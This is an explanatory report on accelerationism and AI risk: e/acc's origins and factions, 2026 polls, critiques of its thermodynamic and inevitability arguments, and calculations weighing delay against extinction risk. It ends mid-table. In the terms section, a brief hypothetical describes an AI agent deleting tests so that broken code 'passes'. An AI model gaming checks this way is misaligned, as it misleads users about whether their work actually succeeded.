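# Accelerationism and the question of who creates AI risk

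## What is accelerationism, and who argues for it?

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change instead of restraining it. Its supporters today apply it mainly to artificial intelligence. They want developers to build more capable systems as fast as they can and governments not to interfere. Their opponents think fast AI development could end in catastrophe. Some of those opponents run AI companies, which has led to a second dispute about who is creating the danger. Critics say these companies are taking part in the reckless race they warn about. Some accelerationists make the same complaint but conclude that the warnings are self-serving and that AI development should go faster.

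Far-right extremists also use the word "accelerationism" for a doctrine of hastening society's collapse through racial violence. That doctrine has little in common with the subject of this report except the name.

### From French theory to Silicon Valley

The word "accelerationism" appeared in a 1967 science fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, but the critic Benjamin Noys gave it its current meaning in 2010, in *The Persistence of the Negative*. He used it to criticize French philosophers of the 1970s, chiefly Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the market's own direction, and they leaned towards going further. Capitalism dissolves customs, loyalties and borders, and they speculated that enough of this might free people from capitalism as well.

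Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, kept the call for acceleration but abandoned most of the hope behind it. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students who mixed philosophy with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They imagined capitalism revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpassed and eliminated humanity. The group had dissolved by the early 2000s. Land later moved to China and took up the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement that rejects democracy and equality and wants chief executives to run states.

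A left-wing version appeared in the 2010s. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that socialists should embrace the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, including the automation of work, and use them to move beyond capitalism. Their version has had little influence on the argument about AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, arrived in May 2022, when four pseudonymous writers published a newsletter on it. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced it on Twitter. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good and has put much effort into the risks of AI. As The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, Jezos admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than about what it wanted. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had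 worked on quantum computing at Google.

By then e/acc had prominent supporters, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, who had both added "e/acc" to their online profiles. The New Atlantis traces the appeal to technologists' support for an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, many of them from the technology industry. People who had expected their colleagues to defend new technology against outsiders found those colleagues asking for restraint, and e/acc gave them a way to object. That October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which brought similar views to a much wider readership.

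### What they want to accelerate towards

Land has expressed support for e/acc, and Andreessen has cited Land, but they don't all want the same thing.

Land treats capital as an autonomous force that is remaking society for its own ends, with humans as its material. He expects the human species to disintegrate once machines improve enough. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. The founders of e/acc defend this aim with an argument from thermodynamics, and they do not insist that the civilisation be human. Andreessen's standard is human abundance, meaning more people with more energy and better lives. Prospect quotes his charge that people who want to slow AI wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

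Accelerationists would disagree about a future in which machines run a thriving economy across many star systems and no people are left. It resembles what Land predicts. It would be a success by Verdon's energy measure and a disaster by Andreessen's. An accelerationist who wants human abundance therefore needs some reason to believe that people will still be in charge, or at least still around, when the abundance arrives. Not everyone in e/acc dismisses this concern. Bayeslord, another of the pseudonymous founders, said that the movement did not oppose work on making AI reliable: "we think reliability engineering is valuable work." Their objection was to letting fear determine the pace of development.

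### Terms that the dispute depends on

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on top of one of their models is not a frontier developer.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. This satisfies the literal request but leaves the program broken. In a small program this is a nuisance, but the worry is that much more capable systems could make the same kind of mistake where nobody can easily undo it.

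An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed few people. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

*Race dynamics* are the pressures that lead competing developers to cut safety work to stay ahead. Suppose two companies each have a new model and would like three more months to test it. Each expects the other to release immediately, so both do. Neither wanted this outcome, but each would have lost customers by waiting alone.

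*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given actor or action. If a company releases a powerful model in March, and a rival would have released an equal one in May, the company has brought the technology forward by two months but has not "created" it in the sense that matters for blame. If the March release also frightened the rival into hurrying and persuaded investors to invest heavily in both firms, its impact is larger. Much of the argument over who adds to AI risk depends on these unobserved alternatives.

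### Who stood where in late 2026

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions that the news agency AFP wrote in September, places venture investors at the centre of the go-faster camp. Andreessen and Tan are there, with David Sacks, previously the White House's AI "czar". So is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose company sells the chips that AI developers use. Most of these people stand to make money from acceleration, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to check their arguments separately from their confidence. They oppose regulation and say that the "doomers" are a front for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. Tan adds that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules.

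President Donald Trump holds a similar position for a different reason. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Because this argument is about a rival rather than progress itself, someone who held it could in principle accept a slowdown that also bound China, while Verdon could not, at least by e/acc's own reasoning.

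Several frontier developers now say they want *pacing*, meaning deliberate limits on how fast frontier capabilities improve, without a stop to development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for this in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. In July, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere had already signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). People in this debate call Anthropic a *safety-focused developer* because its founders gave reducing AI risk as a reason for starting it. The label refers to the company's stated aim, which its record may or may not match. AFP notes that critics call Amodei's stance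 hypocritical, since Anthropic keeps releasing cutting-edge models.

Campaigners for a halt go further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants nobody to build one. AFP calls both Yudkowsky and Amodei "doomers". This grouping is unhelpful for the question of who creates the risk, because Amodei runs a frontier developer and Yudkowsky thinks frontier developers should stop.

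Another set of critics thinks that both sides exaggerate what AI is or soon will be. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, complained of the "fanaticism" of e/acc's founders when they launched it. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she coined the label "TESCREAL" for a cluster of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that in their view influences both accelerationists and doomers. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, treats talk of existential risk as hype that draws attention from present harms. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can still disagree about how fast to develop it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the best-known people warning about AI, has spent years calling their warnings overblown, and AFP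 lists him alongside the accelerationists.

Much of the opposition to AI fits none of these positions. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, described "AI populists" who see the technology as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. They have no particular theory of machine intelligence, and their objection doesn't depend on one. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres.

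### Has e/acc faded while its policies won?

By 2026, people who followed e/acc closely had begun to say that the movement was over. They argued that it lost its purpose once everyone agreed that AI mattered, and that its policies then prevailed without it.

The first half is plausible but rests mostly on impressions. Observers report that few people now mention e/acc on Twitter (now X) or on the technology podcasts that used to discuss it constantly, but none of them gives a count of accounts or posts. Verdon has continued to defend the idea, including in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose alternative, d/acc, would speed up defensive technologies first. The sense of belonging to a rebellious club does seem to have gone. The New Atlantis mentions an informal Twitter poll from the early days in which e/acc's followers split about evenly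 between left and right. After Trump's victory in 2024, founders and investors were invoking the movement to welcome a friendlier administration, so its followers had less to rebel against.

There is better evidence that people with accelerationist views gained power. UnHerd (2025) noted that Sacks had an office in the White House by April 2025, and described three factions pulling the administration in different directions, with the accelerationists pulling hardest. But the "accelerationists" it described were venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, along with Meta and Nvidia. These companies had money at stake and would probably have lobbied against AI regulation even without the e/acc movement, so the movement itself seems to have contributed little more than vocabulary and some enthusiasm.

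E/acc's opposition to regulation and to a slowdown did well in Washington, but its distinctive purpose, the growth of intelligence and energy use for its own sake, has no visible place in the administration's case, which is about China. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were also asking for a slower pace, which would be unlikely if accelerationism had won. So the claim holds in a weaker form, which is that a policy e/acc favoured gained influential backers who mostly had their own reasons for supporting it.

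### What the public thinks about speed

Few Americans want AI to develop faster. Three national polls in 2026 asked almost the same question about its pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, which asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) asked Americans a similar question for The Economist. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, which asked whether AI technology in the US was developing too quickly or too slowly.

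| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Three different pollsters got strikingly similar results for "too quickly" over seven months. The rise in "too slowly" from 2% to 8% may well come from the answers on offer rather than a small revival of accelerationism. Pew recorded 16% of people as "not sure", while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as undecided.

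Majorities of both parties hold this view, though the gap between them varies by poll. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", while AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. Familiarity with AI does not seem to reduce concern. About half of adults in the Pew survey used chatbots. Adults under 30, who are especially likely to use AI, were also the most likely to expect it to harm society, at 48% compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

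Some pollsters have mentioned the drawbacks of slow AI development when asking people whether they prefer it. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording of both questions slightly favours caution, since "get it right" and "careful" are attractive words and few people will choose mistakes. Still, respondents chose caution by more than three to one in both polls, even though the questions between them included accelerationists' two favourite objections to it, lost breakthroughs and lost ground to China.

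The polling suggests that the public is closest to favoring pacing, not a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults also called promoting technological innovation a highly important goal for the government.

### What AI researchers think about speed

Researchers are more divided than the public, and the evidence about them is older. The most useful baseline is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, they answered what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower and 38% faster, while The Decoder reports that 27% chose the current pace. More respondents wanted "much faster" progress (15.6%) than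 "much slower" progress (4.8%).

Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, also gave AI a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is more people than wanted slower progress, so some researchers apparently saw a substantial chance of catastrophe but did not favor slowing down.

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 and published the first results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reported that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the sample size as more than 4,000 in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and believe the survey is the largest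 of its kind. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by their colleague Karanam, concludes that existential threat is not what worries most of the field.

Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed from those used in 2023, so the marked difference in results may not reflect a change in opinion. The newer figure combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a stop, and it concerns frontier development rather than AI progress in general.

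*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some idea of what might be changing minds. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though 25 people are far too few to represent the profession. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies. The group split over whether governments should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost all favoured making developers disclose more about their work.

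## Do physics, evolution or history give us a reason to accelerate?

Most people want AI to develop more slowly, but some accelerationists think such preferences matter little because nobody can refuse. One argument, from thermodynamics, is that the universe favours growing civilisations and that people should help it along. Another, from history, is that technologies arrive once their preconditions exist, whatever anyone decides.

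### The e/acc argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement its argument from physics soon after its launch. They wrote it as a string of quick notes, which come to roughly this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to arrange itself into structures that are good at capturing the energy and dissipating it, meaning that they turn it into waste heat.
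2. Life is one of these structures. Evolution favours whatever replicates well, and intelligence helps living things find more energy.
3. Companies, states and markets continue the process on a larger scale, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
5. People should speed this up, leave markets free to experiment, and not insist that the intelligence be biological.

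*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the fifth step as following the "will of the universe" to the "technocapital singularity". Technocapital is technology and markets viewed as one system, in which each helps the other grow. Letting this system run mostly means not regulating new technology.

Verdon measures the growth on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify the alien civilisations that astronomers might detect. The scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use, regardless of what they use it for. In the version most people now use, a Type I civilisation uses about 10^16 watts, on the order of the power available on a planet. Type II uses 10^26 watts, roughly the output of a star, and Type III uses 10^36, roughly that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,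 where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives it a rating of 0.73. Reaching Type I would take a 500-fold increase, or about three centuries of growth at 2% a year.

Physics is still part of the e/acc case. The episode guide to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon's debate with Buterin, lists more than twenty minutes on thermodynamics and entropy before the two get to their core disagreement.

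### What England's theory shows

The first premise comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who worked on the origin of life at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that sits in surroundings of constant temperature while some outside force keeps pushing on it. The collection starts in state A. Is it more likely to end up in state B or state C? Their answer, in slightly simplified notation, is:

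ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(B→A) / R(C→A)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that belong to a state, which favors disordered states. R is the chance of the process running in reverse. It mostly reflects the height of the barriers along the way, which favors nearby states. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the state, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between paths. If B and C are otherwise equal, the particles will probably end up in whichever state released more heat, and did so more reliably, as it formed.

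A push from outside can carry the particles over a barrier that they would rarely cross by chance. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry them back. In one of the paper's models, a particle sits between two equal barriers, and an outside force makes the left-hand one rise and fall. If the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy before the force acts, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right when the left-hand barrier is lowest. None of this requires reproduction, so the theory might help to explain how ordered structures appeared before natural selection.

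E/acc needs a much stronger claim than this. Dissipation is only one of four terms in the equation, and Perunov and colleagues warn that high average dissipation alone does not make an outcome likely, since much of the heat in a driven system can come from cycles that return it to its starting state. Their equation also concerns the heat released while a structure forms, which doesn't guarantee that the structure will keep dissipating well afterwards. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the link between the theory and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which the final states absorbed energy less well than the states before them.

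Other physicists have found no general rule that more dissipation goes with more life or more complexity. *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024) concludes that the rate at which a steady state produces entropy (loosely, disorder) need not correlate with the state's probability or complexity. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that the quality of a life-supporting process cannot depend only on how much it dissipates.

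Another problem is that England's equation applies to a system driven from outside, as the Earth is by sunlight, and as far as anyone knows nothing outside drives the universe as a whole. This point comes from *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong by someone who accepts England's derivation but doubts what e/acc builds on it. Even for the Earth, the theory predicts rather little. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does bare soil. Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, and nothing lives there. Whether life appears depends on the chemistry, which a scientist would have to study with or without the theory.

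The third premise, about markets, rests on an analogy with evolution. Under a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more within the population. The founding post applies this to markets and argues that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. This is plausible where failures are small. If a hundred restaurants try different menus, the bad ones close and diners are better off. But the argument assumes that the population survives its failures. Nobody would want a hundred laboratories to try different ways of storing smallpox, because one failure could start an epidemic. Accelerationists still need to show that AI is more like restaurants, which they can't do with Fisher's theorem.

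### From a tendency in nature to a duty

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour bigger civilisations, that alone wouldn't show that people should help bring them about. One reader replied to the founding post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the doctor believes the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. A large share of children also used to die of natural causes before the age of five, and most people think it was right to intervene. The LessWrong critique adds that if people can choose whether to help, the universe's tendency to favour bigger civilisations can't be very strong. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane, by comparison, can't choose whether to keep falling.

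Verdon has better replies than the phrase "will of the universe" suggests. In 2026 he said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that lifelike matter is extremely rare and precious, and that morality should not depend on what a mind is made of. He proposed measuring civilisation's progress by how much free energy (energy that can do useful work) it captures. He prefers this to measuring happiness or suffering because he thinks suffering is not an objective quantity in physics.

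This version is an improvement, because captured energy that keeps something alive is a more sensible target than entropy. If entropy were the goal, the best use for almost anything would be to drop it into a black hole. The LessWrong critique compares growing bacteria on a supply of nutrients with throwing the same nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star. The black hole produces vastly more entropy, however long the bacteria multiply. But "precious" is a value judgement that Verdon didn't get from the equations. Once he relies on it, he is doing ethics like everyone else, and other people may reasonably add that friendship or freedom from pain is precious too.

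That energy use is easy to measure is also a weak reason to aim for more of it. A person's weight is easier to measure than their health. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the power, so a household that switches to LEDs moves slightly down the Kardashev scale without being worse off. Verdon could answer that the savings will go into other uses of energy, and often they will. But any benefit to the household would then come from those new uses, some of which might be worthless. Energy use has risen with prosperity for most of modern history because people mostly bought energy for things they wanted. That connection could weaken in an economy where machines do most of the buying.

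Verdon also replies that genes and ideas disappear if they fail to spread, and that a species that stands still will "progressively become low fitness and die out". This may be a good forecast of which values will be common in a thousand years, but it doesn't show which values deserve to be common, since a brutal empire can outgrow a gentle neighbour. It does raise the serious practical worry that a cautious society might lose control of its future to a reckless one. How serious that worry is depends on who the rivals are and what they can do, which thermodynamics can't tell us.

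### Would the argument approve of a future without people?

It probably would. The founding post has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos describes himself there as a post-humanist.

Some readers might accept such a future if the machines had lives worth living. The post says not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever systems with no experiences, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. Everything that makes a machine future attractive depends on this claim, yet the post spends one sentence on it and gives almost no argument. The opposite is at least as easy to imagine. If consciousness uses energy and an unconscious system can do the same work, selection would tend to remove consciousness.

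Verdon has since put more emphasis on what he calls a symbiotic outcome, in which AI extends human lives and some people merge with machines. He told Manifold that he expected every path to happen somewhere, including machines with no human connection, and that he was "at peace" with that. This vision is milder than the founding post's, and Verdon hopes and expects that humans will survive, but nothing in the thermodynamic argument requires that they do.

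### The argument from inevitability

The historical argument does not depend on physics. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give its best-known recent statement in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI models, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

Some accelerationists compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put up. They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact with one another developed writing and bureaucracy separately.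 Kelly (2010) had already used simultaneous inventions to suggest that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, those who refuse it fall behind their competitors, so attempts to prevent it fail. They expect AI that can do whole jobs to be such a technology. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

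The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that one inventor's counterfactual impact can be small. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But this doesn't show what would have happened if every government had agreed to stop aluminium smelting, because none tried. Lists of inventions also leave out what people could have made but didn't. Drago gives examples in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. The Greeks made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years.

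Drago also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any unused technology that it wasn't decisive or that it will be adopted later. This is partly fair. People could judge in advance whether a technology offers a "quick, overwhelming advantage", and the essay names human cloning, which seems to count against the thesis. But the essay gives no threshold for "overwhelming" and no deadline for adoption, so it is hard to say what would prove the thesis wrong.

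### What the cases of restraint prove

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but many countries ban human cloning to produce a child, and nobody has credibly reported a case. So near-universal restraint is possible for at least a generation. Barnett and colleagues reply that few people were ever tempted, because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. That seems right, so cloning is a weak precedent for AI, which can give an advantage within months.

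France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. The two neighbours are similarly wealthy and subject to the same physics, so politics can determine for half a century how far a technology spreads. Politics did not stop anyone from inventing reactors, though. Restraint is also easier when there is a substitute, and the essay points out that countries without reactors could burn coal or gas.

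**Supersonic transport.** Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the United States later banned civil supersonic flight over land. The British and French built Concorde anyway. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor, mainly because it was noisy and burned a lot of fuel. Concorde shows that a working technology can disappear, but it is poor evidence that people can resist a profitable one, since it wasn't profitable.

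**Biological weapons** are the most relevant case, because the technology was military and the countries were rivals. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A great power can evidently renounce a weapon on its own, but a ban without inspections can fail badly. Both countries still had nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up less by renouncing biological ones than it might seem.

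The essay's main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. But eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them. Export controls and inspections helped, partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and hide. American controls on encryption, another of the essay's examples, failed within a few years because anyone could copy the software. Training a frontier AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track, but the finished model is a file that is easy to copy. Restraint should therefore be much easier before developers train a model than after they publish it.

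### "It will come" and "nothing about it can change"

The essay conflates these two claims. It first says that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses. Later it concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". The cases above fit the second statement much better than the first.

Even if very capable AI is certain to arrive, its timing could matter a lot. If researchers need ten years to learn how to keep it under control, they would have enough time if it arrives in twelve years but not if it arrives in three. The form a technology takes can also change. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades while it was uncompetitive and which now competes with fossil fuels on price. The demand for energy was never in doubt, but people had some say over how to meet it. They might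 similarly have some say over which safeguards exist before the most capable AI systems do.

Inevitability also gives no reason to accelerate. If full automation will come whatever anyone does, it doesn't need help from Mechanize. The company's founders say openly that they want it to come sooner, so Drago is unfair to treat their recruiting as evidence that they don't believe their own thesis. They want it sooner because they think full automation would bring enormous wealth and medical cures to billions of people now alive, which is a separate claim from inevitability. If it is true, each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented, and these have to be weighed against the risk of going too fast.

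## When does the cost of delay outweigh the risk of haste?

The best moral argument for speed is that people die while they wait for useful technology. Smallpox killed about two million people a year in the late 1960s. A vaccination campaign ended natural infections in 1977, and if it had taken ten years longer, millions more people would have died. Hundreds of millions of people still live on less than three dollars a day, and they stay poor for longer when technology arrives late. If AI could do for many diseases what the vaccine did for smallpox, slowing it down would also harm people, though nobody could identify which ones.

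### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

Andreessen made the harshest version of this argument in his manifesto. He wrote that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

More people may die if AI arrives later, but it doesn't follow that people who slow it down are like murderers. Murder normally involves an intention to kill. Someone who wants to delay AI because it might kill everyone is trying to save lives, even if they have misjudged the risk. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better safety data. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. If Kelsey had instead held up a safe drug that saved lives, some patients would have died, but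 she still wouldn't have been a murderer.

The accusation would also apply to accelerationists. If blocking a life-saving technology because of a mistaken forecast is murder, releasing a deadly one for the same reason presumably is too. A second article, in Fortune (2023), raised the question of the lives that AI might end, and of whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, and the 2023 pause letter would not have affected a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But this is only a partial answer to Andreessen, because many accelerationists expect general-purpose models to make most medical discoveries.

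### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would end all of those deaths, and only people now alive count, a one-year delay means 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay is then worth it only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million lives on average, which justifies the delay. If it would only cut the risk to 9.5%, it would save 41 million on average, fewer than the 60 million who would die during the delay.

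The number of deaths caused by a delay depends little on how quickly cures would reach people. Suppose AI would end deaths gradually over twenty years. A year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year and still lead to about 60 million more deaths in total. The number of deaths AI would eventually prevent matters much more.

It is optimistic to assume that AI would prevent all of these deaths. If it prevented a tenth, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths, and the break-even point would fall to 0.07 percentage points. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat cheaply. Those children need money, clinics and competent governments more than new discoveries. AI might also help them by making poor countries richer, but that would be slower and less certain than inventing a drug.

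The calculation also depends on how much a year of safety work reduces the risk. If the starting risk is 1%, the year's work has to remove almost three quarters of it to justify the delay. At a starting risk of 10%, it has to remove about 7% of that risk, and at 50% only about 1.5%. Two people with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

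The public argument about extinction from AI seems to be more about predictions than values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, both regarded extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects developers to make AI safe gradually, by building it and fixing what goes wrong. If he is right, a pause before building would add little safety. Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a serious failure, in which case learning by building is itself dangerous. Podcast guests are hardly a random sample, but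 the case for delay does depend on this disagreement, and nobody has measured how much safety a year of delay would add.

### If future generations count

The break-even point falls much further if we also count future people. Suppose 100 billion more people would live in the centuries ahead. A year's delay would still mean 60 million deaths, but extinction would now mean the loss of 108 billion lives, so reducing the risk by 0.06 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay.

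In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, took this reasoning to its extreme. He concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of lives worth living. But that is a tiny fraction of the future, all of which would be lost to extinction. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of what they offer. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

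This conclusion relies on treating the loss of possible people as comparable to the death of actual ones. Many people reject that, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which Harris (2023) explains for non-specialists in *Summary*. The future is only vast if humanity is likely to survive for a long time, so the argument from astronomical numbers needs the danger to be temporary. If the chance of catastrophe were instead 20% in every century, forever, humanity could expect to get through about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add just one.

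Even people who care most about the long-term future have some reason to hurry, because waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs those dangers against the one-off risk of introducing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Waiting makes sense as long as each year removes more risk from AI than other dangers add. If they add 0.1% a year, each year of delay has to reduce the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept even more.

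### Bostrom's surgery patient

More than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom asked the same question on behalf of people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Every day, 170,000 people already die.

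His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

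which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and that safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and m₁ after it (1/1,400 a year). The wait that gives the longest expected life is

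t* = (1/r) × ln [ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. These are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
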